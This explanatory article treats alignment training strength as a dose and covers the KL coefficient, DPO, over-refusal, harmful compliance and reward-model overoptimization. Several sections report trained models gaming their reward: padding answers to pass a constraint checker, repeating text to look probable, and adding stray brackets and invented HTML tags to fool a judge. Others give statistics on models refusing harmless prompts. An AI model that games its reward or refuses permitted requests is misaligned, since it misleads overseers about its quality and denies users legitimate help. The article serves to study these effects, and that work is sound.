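# Dose-response curves for alignment training: how strength and regularization change model behaviour

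## Alignment training described as a dose

Alignment training is the stage of a language model's development that shapes its behaviour towards users, such as how useful its answers are and which requests it refuses. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers can strengthen it, for instance by training for longer or adding more safety examples. A dose-response curve, a standard tool in pharmacology and toxicology, plots a measured effect against the amount of a treatment. For alignment training, it plots some behaviour of the model against the strength of the training.

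Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) reported a three-point dose-response curve in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, one preferred and one not, and saved the model after one, two and four passes through the data (epochs). GPT-4 then compared each saved model's summaries of 512 posts with the original model's. The trained model won 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

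A developer who had only the middle figure, a win rate of 45%, would know that the summaries got worse but not why. The model might not have learned the task yet and need more epochs, or it might have passed its best point and need fewer. The scores on either side show which is true. (Even the first score, 51.8% with a margin of error of one point, is only a slight improvement over no training.) The loss, which is the number that training minimizes, is a poor substitute for the missing scores. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, found that stopping at the best loss on held-out data picked a suboptimal version of the model.

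### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The developer collects prompts with example answers, and training raises the probability the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer. If some of the prompts are harmful and their answers are refusals, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a typical mix of 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with safe refusals.

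Other methods learn from comparisons, in which people or a strong model mark the better of two responses to a prompt. A reward model is a network that learns to score responses so that the scores predict these choices. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that response $y_w$ is preferred to response $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. A response that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred.

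Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then has the language model write responses and adjusts it towards those that score well. Since the reward model is only an estimate, a language model that chases its score without limit will end up exploiting its mistakes. The objective therefore includes a penalty for distance:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

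Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, which is the model before this step, often just after supervised fine-tuning. The KL coefficient β sets how heavily training penalizes $\pi$ for diverging from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

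Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, an answer and a refusal. The reference model refuses half the time and the trained model refuses 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). It would be 0.64 nats if training had pushed refusals to 99%, and zero if training had changed nothing. The order of the two models matters, since swapping them in the 90% case gives 0.51 nats. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples and average it over many prompts.

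Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method behind the Reddit example, skips the reward model. It rests on an exact solution of the RLHF objective, which lets the language model's own probabilities stand in for the reward. For each pair of responses the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

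The margin Δ grows as the model shifts probability from the worse response towards the better one, relative to the reference model. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the whole sequence of stages.

### Dose setting and realised shift

The dose is the strength of alignment training, or of a related intervention, on an ordered scale. The response is any measured behaviour that changes with it. Some researchers already use this language. For example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "dose-response range" for refusals. Developers can adjust the dose in at least five ways.

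| Dose setting | What the developer changes | Larger dose |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient (β) | The price of moving away from the reference model | Smaller β |
| Steps or epochs | How long training runs | More |
| Share of safety data | The mix of training examples | Larger share |
| Extrapolation factor (α) | How far to push the finished weights along the line from the reference model through the trained one | Larger α |
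| Steering strength (s) | The size of a vector added to the model's internal activations while it runs | Larger s |

The first row, β, is often confusing. β multiplies the margin in the DPO loss, so a model trained with a large β needs only a small margin to satisfy the loss and tends to move less from the reference model. Because of the same multiplication, a larger β can also be read as stronger training. *LoX* (2025) calls β the "alignment strength", and *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) likewise treats a larger β in DPO as stronger pressure.

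A small β also doesn't guarantee that the model will move far from where it started. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting at 0.1 and tuning between 0.05 and 0.5, and warns that very small values let the model move freely but provide almost no gradient to move it. *Less is More* (2025) reports the opposite problem. At β = 0.01, two epochs of DPO moved a Mistral model so far that the log probability of the preferred responses fell from −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected ones from −600 to −4,600. Models trained at this setting sometimes produced repeated or chaotic tokens, and their win rates dropped by more than ten points. Both accounts can be right, since the learning rate, the data and the number of steps also affect how far a model moves.

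Two patients can take the same dose of a drug and end up with different concentrations of it in their blood, so careful pharmacology studies record both the dose and the concentration. A similar distinction applies to language models. The dose setting is what the developer chose, and the realised shift is how far the model moved from the reference model, usually measured in KL divergence.

The loss cannot replace a measurement of divergence from the reference model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that the DPO loss depends on β and the margin Δ only through their product. A preference pair has a loss of 0.31 when β = 0.1 and Δ = 10, and also when β = 0.01 and Δ = 100. Two runs can therefore have nearly the same loss curve while their divergences from the reference model differ several-fold.

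### Three responses and how to measure them

Helpfulness is the first response to track. Researchers measure it by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge model picks the trained model's answer over another model's, or by accuracy on tasks with a right answer, such as school mathematics or multiple-choice knowledge questions. Judge models tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval 2 also reports a win rate that corrects for length.

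Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, often one that looks harmful. Lu and colleagues give the example of a question about how to kill a Python process. XSTest contains 250 handwritten prompts of this sort, OR-Bench has about 80,000 machine-written ones, and FalseReject (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a test set of 1,100 that human annotators checked. The sets differ greatly in difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same models on all three, the average refusal rate was 6% on OR-Bench, 12% on XSTest and 40% on FalseReject, which includes only prompts that at least one model had refused.

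The choice of test set can change the shape of a curve as well as its height. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) mixes the output scores of a safety-trained model into those of another model, with an adjustable weight. As the weight rose to 0.5, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 6.7% to 24.4%. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, over-refusal started at 15.1% and stayed below 21%.

Harmful compliance means carrying out a request that the model should refuse. Researchers test for it with sets of harmful requests, such as AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, and a judge model usually labels the replies. Many papers report the result as an attack success rate, which *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) defines as the fraction of harmful prompts that get "a harmful/non-refusal answer". This definition combines two different outcomes, because a model can respond to a harmful request without writing anything harmful.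 *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored both compliance and harmfulness after each epoch of ordinary instruction training. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall.

Judges also differ in how closely they agree with people. For *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), five graduate students labelled 550 responses to harmless but alarming-looking prompts as compliance or refusal. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, a judge built to spot false refusals scored 0.81 against the students. The WildGuard classifier scored 0.60 and the paper's own safety judge 0.48. Anyone who changes judges partway along a curve may mistake the resulting shift in measured refusals for an effect of the dose.

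Each response needs its own curve because no one of them predicts the others. In two studies of safety fine-tuning, harmful outputs fell, but refusals of harmless prompts rose sharply in one and barely changed in the other. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on adversarial prompts cut an eight-billion-parameter model's attack success rate from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%, while refusals of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards) rose from about 20% to between 74% and 84%. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tripled the number of safety examples from 600 to 1,800. The unsafe rate fell from 2.75% to 0.70%, while over-refusal on their validation set went from 11.4% to 12.2%.

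### The shapes a curve can take

On a linear curve, each unit of dose adds the same amount of response. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) found roughly this pattern in groups of interacting agents across 16 languages, where the dose was the share of aligned agents and the response was what the paper calls pathology in the group's behaviour. In the full data, a line with a bend at 50% fitted no better than a straight one, although pilot data had suggested a sudden jump. The paper concludes that "there is no safe dose", but the test is too limited to support this because it checked for a bend only at 50%.

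A saturating curve rises or falls quickly and then levels off. The unsafe rate in Li and colleagues' experiment followed this pattern, falling from 2.75% with 600 safety examples to 1.00% with 1,000 and 0.70% with both 1,600 and 1,800.

An S-shaped curve starts slowly, steepens and then flattens. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) gives an example in reverse, where the dose is harmful training data. A model's harmful score was 2.2 with no such data, 16.2 when it made up 10% of the mix, 57.3 at 30% and 71.3 at 50%. The slow start is faint, and there are only four data points. Accuracy on the mathematics task, meanwhile, fell only from 41.1% to 37.1%, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have seen little sign of the rise in harmfulness.

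In a threshold response, behaviour changes little until the dose crosses some level. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, varied the share of general data in the safety training mix from 10% to 60%. Safety held at shares up to 30% but deteriorated at 40% and above.

Curves can also reverse direction. On every base model they tried, Barla and colleagues saw DPO win rates rise for the first few epochs and then drop. In the Manacá scan, over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as the share of general data rose to 50%, then climbed to 11.8% at 60%. That increase may be noise. The percentages match 11, 2 and 4 refusals out of 34 prompts, and the project used a 34-prompt over-refusal probe while developing the model. If the scan used the same probe, the increase amounts to two prompts.

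Some curves are flat. During reasoning training in *iGRPO* (2026), several small values of β gave such similar scores that the researchers set β to zero. The training method can also flatten a curve. When Pipano and colleagues replaced the DPO loss with their own, the win rate stayed between 50.6% and 51.0% over the same epochs in which DPO's win rate collapsed.

### Where the comparison with drugs is loose

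A doctor can adjust the dose for each patient, but a developer usually releases one model to everybody, so a nurse who asks about lethal quantities of a medicine meets the same caution as someone who means harm. Steering strength is a partial exception, because steering is applied while the model runs and its strength could in principle vary between requests. Clinical curves also often show the share of patients who respond, which reflects differences in their sensitivity, whereas a curve for a single model mostly reflects differences between prompts.

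Unlike a larger dose of a drug, which is more of the same substance, a larger dose of alignment training can teach the model something different. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into training on mathematics problems. When the examples came from the BeaverTails dataset, a larger share made the model less safe. With Aegis, another dataset, a small share helped a great deal, but further increases sometimes raised the attack success rate again. *DataRx* suggests that the first result came from noisy examples and the second from narrow coverage.

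The wording of the examples also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* compared training responses that explain why a request is a problem with responses that also include a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot". The explanations alone led to fewer false refusals at every size of safety set from 256 to 2,048 examples. Li and colleagues kept their 1,200 safety examples and added 1,200 harmless but alarming-looking prompts with helpful answers. Over-refusal dropped from 12.0% to 1.4%, while the unsafe rate rose from 0.85% to 1.10%. The addition halved the safety examples' share of the mix without changing their number, so the size of the dose depends on whether it is measured by share or by number.

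Unlike doctors, developers can try every dose on exact copies of one subject and return to dose zero by reloading the reference model. But a record of the dose has to include the training path as well as the final setting. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, models trained along two paths that ended at the same β differed measurably on the same fixed capability tests.

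## The KL coefficient and how far the model moves

The KL coefficient β has the most complete theory of the five dose settings. For any reward and reference model, a short calculation gives the model that training would reach at each β if it ran long enough. Real runs stop earlier, so their curves differ from the calculated ones, sometimes by a lot.

### The optimum for each β

For a single prompt $x$, RLHF maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

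$$\pi^*_\beta(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta(x)},\qquad Z_\beta(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To check this, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*_\beta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z_\beta$. Putting that in place of $r$ turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z_\beta(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$$

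Training cannot change the first term. A KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*_\beta$, which makes the second term zero. (The equation for $r$ is also where DPO comes from. The $\log Z$ term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when DPO subtracts one reward from the other.)

Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, derive the same form one token at a time. They also note that the divergence over whole responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. A shift of 0.01 nats per token therefore adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

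The solution depends on the reward and β only through their ratio. If every reward is multiplied by ten, β must also be ten times larger to give the same model, so a value such as β = 0.1 means little without the scale of the rewards. The ratio also makes it possible to imitate a different β at decoding time.

Now suppose that a prompt has only two kinds of response, refusals and answers, and that all responses of one kind get the same reward. Let $p_0$ be the reference model's probability of refusing and $g$ the reward gap, meaning the reward for refusing minus the reward for answering. Dividing the optimal probability of one kind by that of the other removes $Z$, and

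$$\log\frac{p_\beta}{1-p_\beta}=\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac{g}{\beta}$$

The log-odds of refusing change linearly with 1/β, with slope $g$. The probability of refusing follows a logistic curve, which has the S shape described earlier.

### A harmful prompt and a harmless one

Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful prompt 20% of the time, and the reward model scores refusal one point higher than answering. Suppose also that the reference model refuses a harmless but alarming prompt, such as the question about killing a Python process, 5% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores refusal 0.3 points higher. The formula gives these optimal refusal probabilities, which determine the divergence on each prompt.

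| β | Refusal of harmful prompt | KL on harmful prompt (nats) | Refusal of harmless prompt | KL on harmless prompt (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.07 | under 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

The useful values of β are around 0.25. For the model to refuse the harmful prompt at least 90% of the time and the harmless one at most 20% of the time, β must be between about 0.19 and 0.28. Lowering the 20% limit narrows this range, and below about 13% no β meets both requirements.

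The last few points of safety come with a larger increase in refusals of the harmless prompt. Lowering β to about 0.17 raises refusal of the harmful prompt from 93% to 99%, but it also raises refusal of the harmless prompt from 15% to 24%. At β = 0.1, refusal of the harmful prompt has almost no room left to rise, and the model refuses the harmless prompt about half the time.

Measuring the divergence only on harmful prompts would give little warning of this. On the harmful prompt, the divergence can never exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats, because a model that always refuses cannot refuse any more often. As β falls from 0.25 to 0.1, the divergence rises by about a quarter on the harmful prompt and more than tenfold on the harmless one.

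The whole problem arises because the reward model mistakenly scores refusing the harmless prompt above answering it. If it had scored the answer higher, a smaller β would have reduced over-refusal. A larger β slows both the damage from a wrong preference and the benefit from a right one in the same way.

### A safety sweep

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, varied β over a hundredfold range in safety training. Their method, SIRL, needs no labels because aligned models tend to be more confident when they refuse a harmful request than when they comply. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average entropy per token (a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) was 0.48 in safe responses to jailbreak attempts and 1.16 in harmful ones. SIRL samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those with the lowest entropy, with a KL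 penalty for moving away from the original model.

The response measured was defence success, the share of jailbreak attempts that fail, averaged over 20 attack methods. It fell from 99.7% at β = 0.0001 to 93.6% at β = 0.01. But at the weak-penalty end, capability scores fell by 5.6 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and by 3.7 points on HumanEval, a programming test. Capability scores were highest at β = 0.005, where defence success was still 98.3%.

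We can use those numbers to roughly test the logistic formula. The result at β = 0.001 matches the paper's main result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had a defence success of 84.3% before SIRL. If that is the model in the sweep, the log-odds of a successful defence should rise from their value at 84.3% in proportion to 1/β. The last column below shows this prediction, scaled to fit the result at β = 0.01.

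| β | Defence success | Gain in log-odds | Gain predicted from β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.6% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | 3.0 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | 4.1 | 100 |

The prediction is fairly accurate for the first halving of β but very inaccurate after that. Cutting β by another factor of fifty less than doubles the gain. The most likely reason is finite training, since the number of steps limits how far the model can move even when there is almost no penalty. Averaging over 20 attacks also flattens the curve, because some attacks are much harder to resist than others.

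Shen and colleagues' sweep does not include the over-refusal rate at each β, which is the most important measurement for choosing a dose. They mention that SIRL models occasionally refuse harmless questions late in training, and they suggest stopping early or tuning the KL penalty. This side effect is not surprising, because training rewards confidence whether or not the prompt is harmful.

### When a stronger penalty only undoes the training

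A developer who sees an unwanted side effect might raise β until the effect disappears. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the intended benefit remains after β is raised.

They study instruction following with constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of words. The program checks only the constraint, so a useless response can earn the full reward. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation and replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". A model that trains on this reward can learn to do the same.

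The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, at seven values of β from 0 to 0.05. They measured the percentage of responses that met the constraints and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the quality of the responses from 1 to 10.

| Training | Constraints met | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 |
| Program's reward, β = 0.001 | 41.4% | 2.16 |
| Program's reward, β = 0.05 | 23.0% | 3.98 |
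| CALIF, β = 0.001 | 28.8% | 4.01 |

Raising β moved the model back along the same path it had taken. At β = 0.05, quality and nearly everything else had returned to where they started, and less than one of the 19 points gained at β = 0.001 remained.

CALIF, the researchers' own method, changes the reward instead. The original model first writes two responses to each training prompt, one with the constraints and one without. The method then scores how likely each response is as a reply to the request without the constraints, and these two likelihoods set a range. A response that satisfies at least one constraint earns a small bonus if its likelihood falls in the range, and a response above the range earns nothing at all. CALIF lost about two thirds of the improvement in constraints met but kept quality intact. Bonuses from 0.001 to 1 all improved constraint satisfaction without lowering quality,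 and the method also worked with β at zero.

The range has an upper limit because text can be very probable under the reference model and still be bad. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood directly, without limits, the average log-likelihood per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but quality fell to 1.91. The model had learned to repeat itself, which makes text easy to predict, and its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens.

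### Distance without direction

KL divergence doesn't measure the direction in which a model moves. The shift from 50% to 90% refusal in the earlier example produced a KL divergence of 0.37 nats, and a shift from 50% to 10% would produce the same value. The reward determines the direction. Capping the KL divergence limits the harm only if the reward model's extreme errors are rare enough.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tried to control the direction separately. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, both to label the preference data and to score the finished models. Training used only a proxy reward model fitted to those labels.

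The baseline was Dr.GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The researchers' method, SignCert-PO, computes for each response the smallest change to the last layer of the proxy reward model that would move its score across that average. It gives less weight to responses for which a small change is enough, and reverses the update for those that need the smallest changes.

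After 2,000 steps at β = 0.01, the Dr.GRPO model's summaries beat human-written ones in 21.0% of comparisons and the SignCert-PO model's in 60.0%, compared with 15.7% for the original model. As the Dr.GRPO model moved away from the reference, the proxy's agreement with the gold model on pairs of its summaries fell towards chance (50%), while under SignCert-PO agreement stayed around 60%. SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty, since the gold reward collapsed under both methods at β = 0.001.

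The 39-point difference probably overstates SignCert-PO's advantage. Ono and colleagues chose β for the Dr.GRPO baseline from 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, so they tried nothing between 0.01 and 0.1. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran Dr.GRPO on the same task with the same base model and gold reward model, but searched between 0.03 and 0.08 and got a win rate of 62.2%. The two sets of runs also differed in learning rate, sampling temperature and amount of preference data, so the coarse grid may not explain the whole difference between the two Dr.GRPO results. The gap between the methods is smaller when each is measured at its best point during training, with 55.8% for Dr.GRPO and 62.1% for SignCert-PO.

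### Moving the reference model

Ackermann and colleagues test more cleanly whether β alone determines the result. They use reference resets, in which the current model becomes the new reference model after a set number of steps, usually 200. The penalty then measures distance from a recent version of the model, so the total distance from the original can keep growing.

The closed-form solution predicts exactly what this should do. Each completed round multiplies the probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again, so after $k$ rounds

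$$\pi_k(y|x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the same optimum as a single round at β/k. In the refusal example, four rounds at β = 1 would give the values in the row for β = 0.25. In terms of the optimum alone, resets are an indirect way of choosing a smaller β.

Resets worked better than an equivalent reduction in β. The researchers compared β = 0.3 with resets against β = 0.06 without, which have the same optimum after five rounds. By step 1,200 the proxy rewards were similar, as the formula predicts, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. With β tuned separately for each method, resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1% and that of Pythia 2.8B from 68.5% to 76.4%. Qwen2.5-0.5B gained 16 points, while Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at about 82%.

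A second control kept the original reference model and lowered β to β/2 in the second round, β/3 in the third and so on, so the optimum in every round was again the same as with resets. This schedule did better than a constant β but worse than the resets.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that training takes. Within each round, the reward rises quickly and then levels off. If training continues past that point, the model settles into a flatter region, where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward, and the proxy reward model scores its responses more accurately. The next round then starts where the proxy is more reliable. The measurements fit this account, but the supporting proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, an assumption that text generation doesn't meet.

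The researchers then dropped the KL penalty and penalized steep gradients directly. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model started with a win rate of 26.3%. Its win rate rose to 44.2% after training without a penalty, 52.8% with a tuned KL penalty and 59.2% with the gradient penalty.

### Removing the reference model

Another way to find out what the penalty contributes is to replace it. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, swapped the KL term for a bonus on the model's own entropy, which rewards it for keeping many responses possible. The optimum has the same form as before but without $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

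$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In effect the reference model is now one that gives equal probability to every possible string of text, most of which is gibberish.

They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well with a KL penalty, the entropy version quickly overoptimized at all three sizes, meaning the proxy reward rose while real quality fell. No entropy coefficient prevented this. The smallest model trained stably at 10⁻⁷, but it did about as well with the entropy coefficient at zero, so the entropy bonus did not explain the stability. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its starting point even at half that rate.

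As a model drifts from the reference model, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. The entropy bonus grows when the model produces text to which it gives low probability, so drifting into strange text can increase the bonus. In the experiments, the bonus shrank during stable runs and grew during runs that collapsed. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, so the surprising result that the middle size did worst could be chance. The contrast with the KL penalty is less likely to be chance, because it appeared in many configurations.

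### Why the same β gives different shifts

β is therefore a poor measure of dose when two experiments differ in anything else. Shen and colleagues explored values up to 0.01, while Ackermann and colleagues tuned Dr.GRPO with the same kind of penalty over a range that starts at 0.03.

The scale of the reward is one reason. SIRL divides each reward by the standard deviation within its group of responses, while Dr.GRPO leaves the differences as they are. In the refusal example, there are two kinds of response, so the standard deviation is the gap times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of responses that are refusals, and dividing by it cancels the size of the gap. In a large group of responses from the reference model, the correct gap of 1 on the harmful prompt becomes 2.5 and the mistaken gap of 0.3 on the harmless prompt becomes 4.6, so training reinforces the mistake more strongly.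 The effect is weaker in small groups, because many of them will contain no refusal of the harmless prompt to reinforce.

The best β also depends on the model. Ono and colleagues selected β by final win rate on the summarization task, which gave 0.01 for Pythia 1B and 0.1 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The length of the run also affects how far the model moves. The Dr.GRPO run that finished at 21.0% had earlier reached 55.8% at the same β. Its gold reward peaked at a divergence of around 100 nats and declined as the model kept moving. At a fixed β, the model has moved a different distance at each step before it reaches the optimum, which is one reason a KL penalty can act much like early stopping.

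The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model, and when the KL penalty is weak, it can matter more than β. The formula for the optimal policy includes neither the learning rate nor the number of steps. At β = 0, an infinitely strong dose, the formula puts all probability on the highest-scoring response. Developers still routinely train at β = 0 and get usable models, because the run ends long before the model reaches that point.

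Whether a given penalty helps also depends on how reliable the reward is. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with β at either 0 or 0.05. The reward came from either a rule that compared the final answer with the correct one or a small language model acting as judge.

| Model and reward | Accuracy before training | β = 0 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
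| 1.5B, rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.5B, judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| 1.5B, judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and barely changed the larger one's. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all of its ability when trained without a penalty, and the penalty prevented that. Smaller models trained without a penalty had learned to get high scores from the judge by adding stray brackets and invented HTML tags. Developers' choices partly follow this pattern. The GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, but the Kimi K2 team kept it.

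Recording how far the model actually moved, alongside β, removes much of the confusion, but models at the same divergence can still behave differently. In Çağatan and Akgün's runs without a reference model, the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models drifted steadily from their starting points without collapsing immediately. At similar divergences, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had already overoptimized severely.

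## Why reward rises and then falls

In several of the runs described so far, the proxy reward kept rising while the real quality of the responses improved and then declined. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this decline, which they called overoptimization, and fitted formulas to it. The GPT-3 models they used are now very old, but later researchers have fitted the same formulas to other models and training methods.

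### The gold reward model experiment

Every point on such a curve needs many judgements of response quality, and collecting them from people is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. They set aside 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

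They then optimized a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling has the unchanged model write n responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n is a larger dose. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights, and because most runs had no KL penalty, the number of training steps set the dose. They rescaled the gold score so that the starting model's average score is zero and one unit is one standard deviation.

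One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters selected these answers as n grew:

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

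Picking the sample with the highest proxy score gave the right answer with ten samples, but with a hundred it gave a wrong answer with a much higher proxy score. Gold scores for a single prompt jump around like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

### How far best-of-n moves the model

Best-of-n has no training run in which to measure KL divergence, but a short calculation gives it. Suppose that no two responses have the same proxy score, and let $u$ be the share of the original model's responses that score lower than a given one. For the original model, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The largest of $n$ independent draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, so

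$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence is 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 responses and 10.0 nats for the best of 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper limit. It is accurate when each response is so unlikely that the n samples almost never include duplicates. In their counterexample, a model has only two possible outputs, each with a probability of one half, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is close to accurate for long free-form answers, but it would exaggerate how far best-of-n moves a model that often gives the same refusal word for word.

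### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Writing $R$ for the gain in gold reward over the starting model, they found that these formulas fit well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The gain coefficient $a$ sets how fast the reward rises at first, and the loss coefficient $b$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. (In the paper, they are written α and β, but this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) The researchers chose both formulas empirically, by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted and extrapolated best. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

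Reward peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a-2bd$, so the peak is at $d=a/(2b)$, with a reward of $a^2/(4b)$. (A caption in the paper mislabels $a/(2b)$, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $a-b\log d-b$, so the peak is at $\log d=a/b-1$. Substituting this into the reward formula gives a peak reward of $R=b\,d$.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
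|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $a/(2b)$ | $\exp(a/b-1)$ |
| Reward at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\exp(a/b-1)$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $a/b$ | $\exp(a/b)$ |
| Illustrative constants | $a=1$, $b=0.2$ | $a=1$, $b=0.4$ |
| Peak with these constants | $d=2.5$, KL = 6.25 nats, $R=1.25$ | $d=4.48$, KL = 20.1 nats, $R=1.79$ |

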